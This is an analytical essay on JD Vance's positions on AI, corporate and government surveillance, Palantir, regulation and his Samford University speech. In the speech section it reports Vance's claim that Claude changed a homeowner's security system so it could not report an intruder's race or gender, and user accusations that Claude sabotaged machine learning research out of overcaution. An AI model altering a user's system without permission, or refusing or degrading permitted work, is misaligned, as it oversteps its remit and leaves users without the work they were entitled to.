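On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

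A warning about companies alone doesn't account for the dispute, in which a company was trying to restrain the government. But a supplier's terms are weak protection for the public, because the supplier can change them or the government can buy from a competitor, as it did within hours. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that AI-enabled mass surveillance could continue under current law regardless of what the contracts forbade. Congress could stop it by restricting purchases of data, which would apply to every supplier.

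### Vance, Thiel and Palantir

Some critics doubt Vance's concern about surveillance because of his ties to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir. Thiel hired Vance at his investment firm in 2017 and later backed Vance's own firm. He introduced Vance to Trump in 2021 and gave $15 million to a group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

*President mass surveillance*, a study by VanDowe and Van Bloem for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, collects attacks on these ties from the right. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, called Vance "a creation of" Thiel's efforts to build a surveillance state. The comedian Tim Dillon accused Vance and other officials of "a little bit of gaslighting" after Vance spoke about mass surveillance in June 2026. Dillon asked why an administration worried about Chinese-style control would have Palantir merge Americans' health, tax and criminal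 records. The study also quotes conservatives who defend Palantir, including Ben Shapiro, who argues that rejecting AI would mean losing to China.

Several of the critics are extremists, including the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and one guest on a far-right podcast presented Palantir as part of a Jewish plot. Dillon's question is fair, though Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans. VanDowe and Van Bloem record no reply from Vance to the charge that he serves Palantir's interests.

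Thiel's backing of Vance is well documented, but none of this shows that Vance helped Palantir win a contract. The company worked for ICE under Obama and Biden, long before Vance held office, and its software is useful to any administration that wants to combine data. The ties do create a conflict of interest. If Vance supported limits on linking government databases, he would be acting against a company that made his most important backer rich. Vance named only Google when he talked about AI companies' faults. He could answer some of the suspicion by saying what limits he would put on Palantir's government work.

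### Why companies are still a separate danger

Commercial surveillance can harm people even if the government never buys the data. An employer can reject an applicant because of an inferred illness, and a shop can charge a customer more based on their habits. The Fourth Amendment doesn't protect either person, because it restricts the government. They also can't vote out the company's directors or use a public records law to request their files. A ban on government purchases would still let data brokers sell the same data to everyone else.

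A strict privacy law for companies likewise wouldn't have stopped the IRS from sending tax records to ICE. This supports treating corporate and government surveillance as separate problems, and Vance was entitled to raise only one of them in a short television answer. But the two share much of the same data. If an app never stores a user's location, a broker can't sell it and an agency can't buy it, so limits on collection would restrain both kinds of surveillance. Those limits would also deprive the FBI of data it calls valuable, which gives the government a reason not to impose them.

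In a 2023 Pew Research survey, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about how companies used the data they collected, and 71% said the same about the government. Republicans' concern about the government had risen from 63% in 2019 to 77%, while Democrats' had stayed at about 65%. Pew asked about data in general, not AI. It also conducted the survey while Biden was president, so the partisan gap may be quite different under the current Republican administration.

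## What has Vance said and done about AI before and since?

Vance complained about the politics of technology companies before he became vice president, and that complaint has changed little. He has warned about surveillance less often, and until 2026 those warnings were mostly about governments. He has opposed strict regulation of AI throughout, although he now talks more about the harm AI could do to workers. There is no public record of him backing a general limit on what companies may collect about Americans.

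### Google and other large companies

In February 2024, while still a senator, Vance wrote on X that it was time to break up Google. He argued that a progressive company had monopoly control over information, and that this mattered more than any other election integrity issue. He didn't mention privacy, even though Google's advertising business depends on personal data.

That month he also said that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job. Khan's FTC was bringing cases against data brokers at the time, but Vance liked her for her willingness to take on the largest technology companies.

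Vance was a member of the Senate Commerce Committee when it held a hearing on privacy and AI in July 2024. He used the hearing to warn about the heads of large technology companies who were urging Congress to regulate AI quickly, rather than about what companies do with personal data. He worried that rules written under pressure from them would help them more than consumers.

He made the same argument in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, where he said governments should ask, when a huge company requests safety rules, whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In July 2026 he warned of an AI monopoly. In September he said companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse". Sunil (2026) reported that remark in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, along with his opposition to slowing the technology down.

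The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, but many AI companies and their investors are trying to prevent regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It also makes sense to ask who gains from a lack of regulation, and Vance has said much less about that.

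Vance has distrusted large technology companies since at least 2024, but his remedy has become vaguer. He once wanted to break up Google, but he does not appear to have proposed anything comparable for an AI company.

### Surveillance

Before 2026, Vance's strongest statements about surveillance were about governments. In October 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone networks and reportedly targeted his phone, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the hackers had used access built for the American government after the Patriot Act. That law expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the requirement to build such access comes mainly from a 1994 law. His larger point was sound, because access built for American investigators could also let in Chinese spies.

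In Paris four months later, he described surveillance as something authoritarian governments did with AI. He also complained that Europe's GDPR left small firms with endless legal costs. The loss of apps after the law took effect partly supports that complaint. But the GDPR is the best-known law against the sort of monitoring he would warn about a year later, and he didn't say what a lighter version should keep.

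The February 2026 interview was therefore a change, because Vance said companies were doing the spying. He returned to AI and mass surveillance in another interview that June, which drew the accusations of hypocrisy over Palantir described earlier. That makes it less likely that he was just politely agreeing with the host in February. But none of the passages reporters quoted from his December speech mentions privacy or surveillance by companies.

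### Regulation

Vance set out his general view of AI policy in a speech at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a remark that Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

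The Paris speech worried some of Vance's own supporters. In March 2025, he spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, Andreessen Horowitz's conference in Washington. According to a transcript from The American Presidency Project, he said he had received "some pushback" from people worried about AI's disruptive effects, and that a journalist had seen a tension in the Paris speech between "techno-optimists" and the populist right. He called himself a proud member of both camps, a remark that also appears in The Singju Post's transcript. He then argued that companies' reliance on cheap labor had hurt American workers, and that new technology would make workers more productive.

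That may well be true of many jobs, but it doesn't settle how much of the gain would go to workers rather than the owners of the technology.

Vance's position on state AI laws shifted. In June 2025, while Congress was debating the ten-year moratorium, he told the podcaster Theo Von that he could see both sides. By February 2026 he was arguing for one national standard and against California's influence. This brought him closer to the White House and much of the industry, while governors such as DeSantis were moving the other way.

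His tone grew darker in 2026, but his policies did not change to match. On May 28 he spoke to the Air Force Academy's graduating class about AI in war. He echoed Pope Leo XIV's concern that people using AI should keep their moral clarity, but also urged the graduates not to avoid new technology (Cella, 2026, *Vance Echoes Pope Leo’s Message on AI in AF Commencement Address*). In early September he said on a podcast that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Less than two weeks later he told Americans they "should not be scared" of it.

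A person can hold both views about a powerful technology, but someone who strongly held the more pessimistic one would normally want more safeguards. Vance opposed calls for them that month.

### The Samford speech

On December 1, 2026, Vance spoke to students at Samford University, a Baptist-affiliated school near Birmingham, Alabama. It was his first major speech since Republicans lost Congress. In *JD Vance lays out a 2028-caliber vision for Samford students*, Everett (2026) thought he sounded like a presidential candidate. Most of the speech was about the cost of living. Vance said that about half of 30-year-olds were married and owned a home in the 1960s, compared with 12% today. He called wealth inequality a real problem and criticized Republicans in Congress who had refused to deal with health care.

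He connected AI to that argument. In the speech he called it "SI", for superintelligence, the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use since September. He said he expected it to create great prosperity but that it could also produce extreme inequality. He said robots would not take every job but could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", as quoted in Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a summary of the press coverage. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), he said the outcome would depend on whose interests regulation served.

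This was a noticeable change from Paris, where he had mostly presented regulation as a threat to growth. At Samford he said it could help workers if the government wrote it for their benefit. He had also asked in Paris whom a safety rule would benefit, but there he used the question as a reason for suspicion. He did not explain at Samford what an AI law written for workers would contain. The economic proposals reported from the speech included a cap on credit card interest and a tax credit for family caregivers, neither of which concerns AI.

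His remarks on political bias were much sharper than those in February. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), an Indian news agency's report, quotes him as saying that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of almost every powerful model were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He said that without accountability to the public, they would build their worldview into every search and answer.

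The claim about the creators is too broad. Employees of large technology companies tend to give more money to Democrats, but the people who run AI companies are harder to classify. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump. The creators' beliefs are also a poor predictor of a model's output, since most of the political lean measured in models seems to be unintentional.

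As an example of bias, Vance said Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. Press accounts repeated the story without adding the homeowner's name, the instructions Claude had received or a response from Anthropic. A description of an intruder is useful to the police, so if Claude changed the system without permission, the homeowner had good reason to be angry, whatever the politics.

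But developers have nonpartisan reasons to be careful with software that sorts people on camera by race, since it would also sort the neighbors and the mail carrier. The model might also have been too cautious in this episode. Three days before the speech, Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research, and that Anthropic blamed excessive caution. Nobody has shown that the two problems had the same cause.

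Vance's example is odd for someone who had warned in February about AI surveillance, because he was complaining that an AI system had made a camera record less about people. The two positions don't contradict each other, since a homeowner watching his own front door is different from a company watching its customers.

He then said of biased answers that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech". A slanted answer can mislead people, but it doesn't stop them from saying what they think. The argument is stronger when a chatbot refuses to help someone write a lawful political opinion, or when officials press a company to suppress one. Vance seems to have had officials in mind too. According to Semblen, he said that unless Congress wrote free-speech protections for the age of AI, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American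 history".

The White House had already asked Congress in March for a law against such pressure. The law would also bind Trump and, if he won, Vance, but it wouldn't cover the developers' own worldviews, which were Vance's first complaint.

### Replies to the speech

Conservatives argued mainly about the economics. According to Semblen, the commentator Ben Shapiro said the speech mirrored Democratic priorities, while Trump said Vance "did a very good job" and Robby Soave of the libertarian magazine Reason said "Bravo". Matthews (2026), in *Vance Speech at Christian University Draws Mixed Reactions From Conservatives*, quoted a critic who compared Vance to Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

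The pollster Rich Baris and the activist Jack Posobiec defended Vance two days later in a conversation described in *RICH BARIS to JACK POSOBIEC* (Nightingale, 2026). Baris said that the speech "wasn't socialism" and that it returned the Republican Party to its older tradition of looking after American businesses and families. He also praised Vance for using Christian faith as a reason to care about others' suffering.

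Both men shared Vance's fear of censorship. Posobiec said that OpenAI had banned Real America's Voice, a conservative broadcaster, from ChatGPT and then apologized for closing the account by mistake. He took this as a sign that technology companies were preparing for the Democrats' return. Baris said he had lost advertising income on many of his old videos within two days of the election. These are the defenders' own accounts, and a ban that OpenAI corrected as a mistake is weak evidence of a plan. But the accounts do show why warnings about censorship appeal to conservative broadcasters, whose income depends on a few large companies.

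Molloy replied in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, on December 5. Her headline called the right's complaint about liberal bias a "con", and she objected to Vance's exemption for Musk. "Con" goes too far, given what most tests have found. Her objection about Musk is much stronger. Vance was right that Musk isn't a progressive, but he had said the danger was that developers without accountability would put their worldview into their models. That danger exists whatever the worldview is, as the changes to Grok's instructions showed.

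### What he has done

Vance has done far less about company surveillance than his words would suggest. None of the bills he sponsored during his two years in the Senate became law. The best known was a rail safety bill that he wrote with Sherrod Brown, Ohio's Democratic senator, after a train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Another, with the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, would have ended a tax advantage for very large mergers. Both would have imposed costs on big companies, and the merger bill fits his stated distrust of corporate power. Neither would have limited the data companies collect, and Vance did not lead a general privacy bill.

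As vice president, Vance could still have campaigned for a bill or announced a proposal. He does not appear to have publicly endorsed the SECURE Data Act, which his party introduced two months after the interview, or to have called for limits on data brokers, face recognition in shops or the monitoring of workers. Nothing public connects him to the FTC's inquiry into personalized prices and pay.

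He came closest with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A 2024 law required its owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, partly because Congress feared the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data. Trump gave Vance a leading role in finding a buyer. The deal closed in January 2026 and put a group of mostly American investors in control, with the software company Oracle storing American users' data. Vance had said protecting Americans' privacy was one of the deal's aims.

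The deal may well make it harder for Beijing to get the data. But it changed who controls the data without limiting how much the app collects, and it does not stop TikTok's new owners from profiling a teenager based on what she watches. The new company's privacy policy, published that same month, allowed it to collect users' precise location with their permission, and the company still sells targeted ads.

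Vance also worked against a foreign government's surveillance. Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it a way to read encrypted backups, including those of people outside Britain. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand and credited Vance with helping. That autumn, news outlets reported that Britain had made a new demand limited to British users. The talks probably made Americans' data safer from the British government, but not from Apple.

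The administration did more about company power, though it is hard to tell how much Vance contributed. The Justice Department kept asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, in a case that began during Trump's first term. A judge refused in September 2025 but ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Gail Slater, who had advised Vance in the Senate, ran the department's antitrust division from March 2025 until she left in February 2026. Her appointment suggests that Vance or his allies had some influence over competition policy, though her early departure suggests that this influence was limited.

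### Three explanations

One explanation is that Vance consistently distrusts concentrated corporate power. This accounts for his wish to break up Google, the merger bill, his praise for Khan, a Democratic regulator, and his suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. He held these views before he was a candidate for vice president, and praising Khan won him little favor with business donors.

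But his distrust is selective. Musk has unusual power over information because he controls a leading AI developer, a social network and a fleet of satellites, yet he is the only AI developer Vance has exempted from criticism. Vance has also largely spared Palantir in public. The companies he names, Google and Anthropic, are ones he considers progressive. His record fits a dislike of power held by political opponents better than a dislike of corporate power in general.

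Another explanation is that he is trying to hold together two groups he needs, technology investors and populist voters. Vance came close to saying this in March 2025, when he claimed to belong to both camps. It would explain why he could see both sides of a ban on state AI laws, and why he warns of "wage slaves" while opposing calls to slow AI down. He has sided with the investors on the main decisions about regulation, and has mostly offered populists warnings about AI. A speech about surveillance costs an AI company very little compared with what it could lose under a law requiring consent to use chat logs.

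Vance's hostility to Google is also less of a problem for investors than it seems. A firm like Andreessen Horowitz makes money when start-ups take business from large companies, so it can agree with him that regulation protects Google. But this doesn't explain everything, because if Congress passed a law against biased answers, it would also apply to the developers that investors have funded.

Many commentators prefer a third explanation, that Vance is preparing to run for president in 2028. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called his September remarks a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Even his defenders see an electoral purpose. Posobiec thought the Samford speech was aimed at young men, whom the party had lost in the midterms. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after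 losses* (2026) reported that Vance was weighing a campaign and that the defeat had jeopardized his political future. According to Semblen, his chance of winning the nomination on betting markets was 32% around the time of the speech, down from roughly 50%.

The timing supports the electoral explanation, since his strongest language about AI and inequality came four weeks after his party did badly at the polls. But electoral motives don't explain where his views came from. He was already attacking Google's politics in early 2024, and a candidate who cared only about Republican voters might have dropped federal preemption, which DeSantis was already using against him. Politicians also often campaign on things they believe, so an electoral motive wouldn't make his position insincere.

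Vance's attempt to satisfy both investors and populists explains the most about his record on AI. Ambition probably explains why he talks about AI more darkly than he used to, and his distrust of progressive companies explains which ones he attacks. Nobody outside his circle can directly check these judgments about his motives.

The new Congress may be a better test of Vance's concern about surveillance. He said at Samford that he would cooperate with Democrats who were "serious about helping working people". Some of them will probably propose limits on how employers monitor staff or use personal data to set pay. If Vance backed one of those bills against the objections of the technology investors who support him, it would be the first time he had given anything up to act on that concern.
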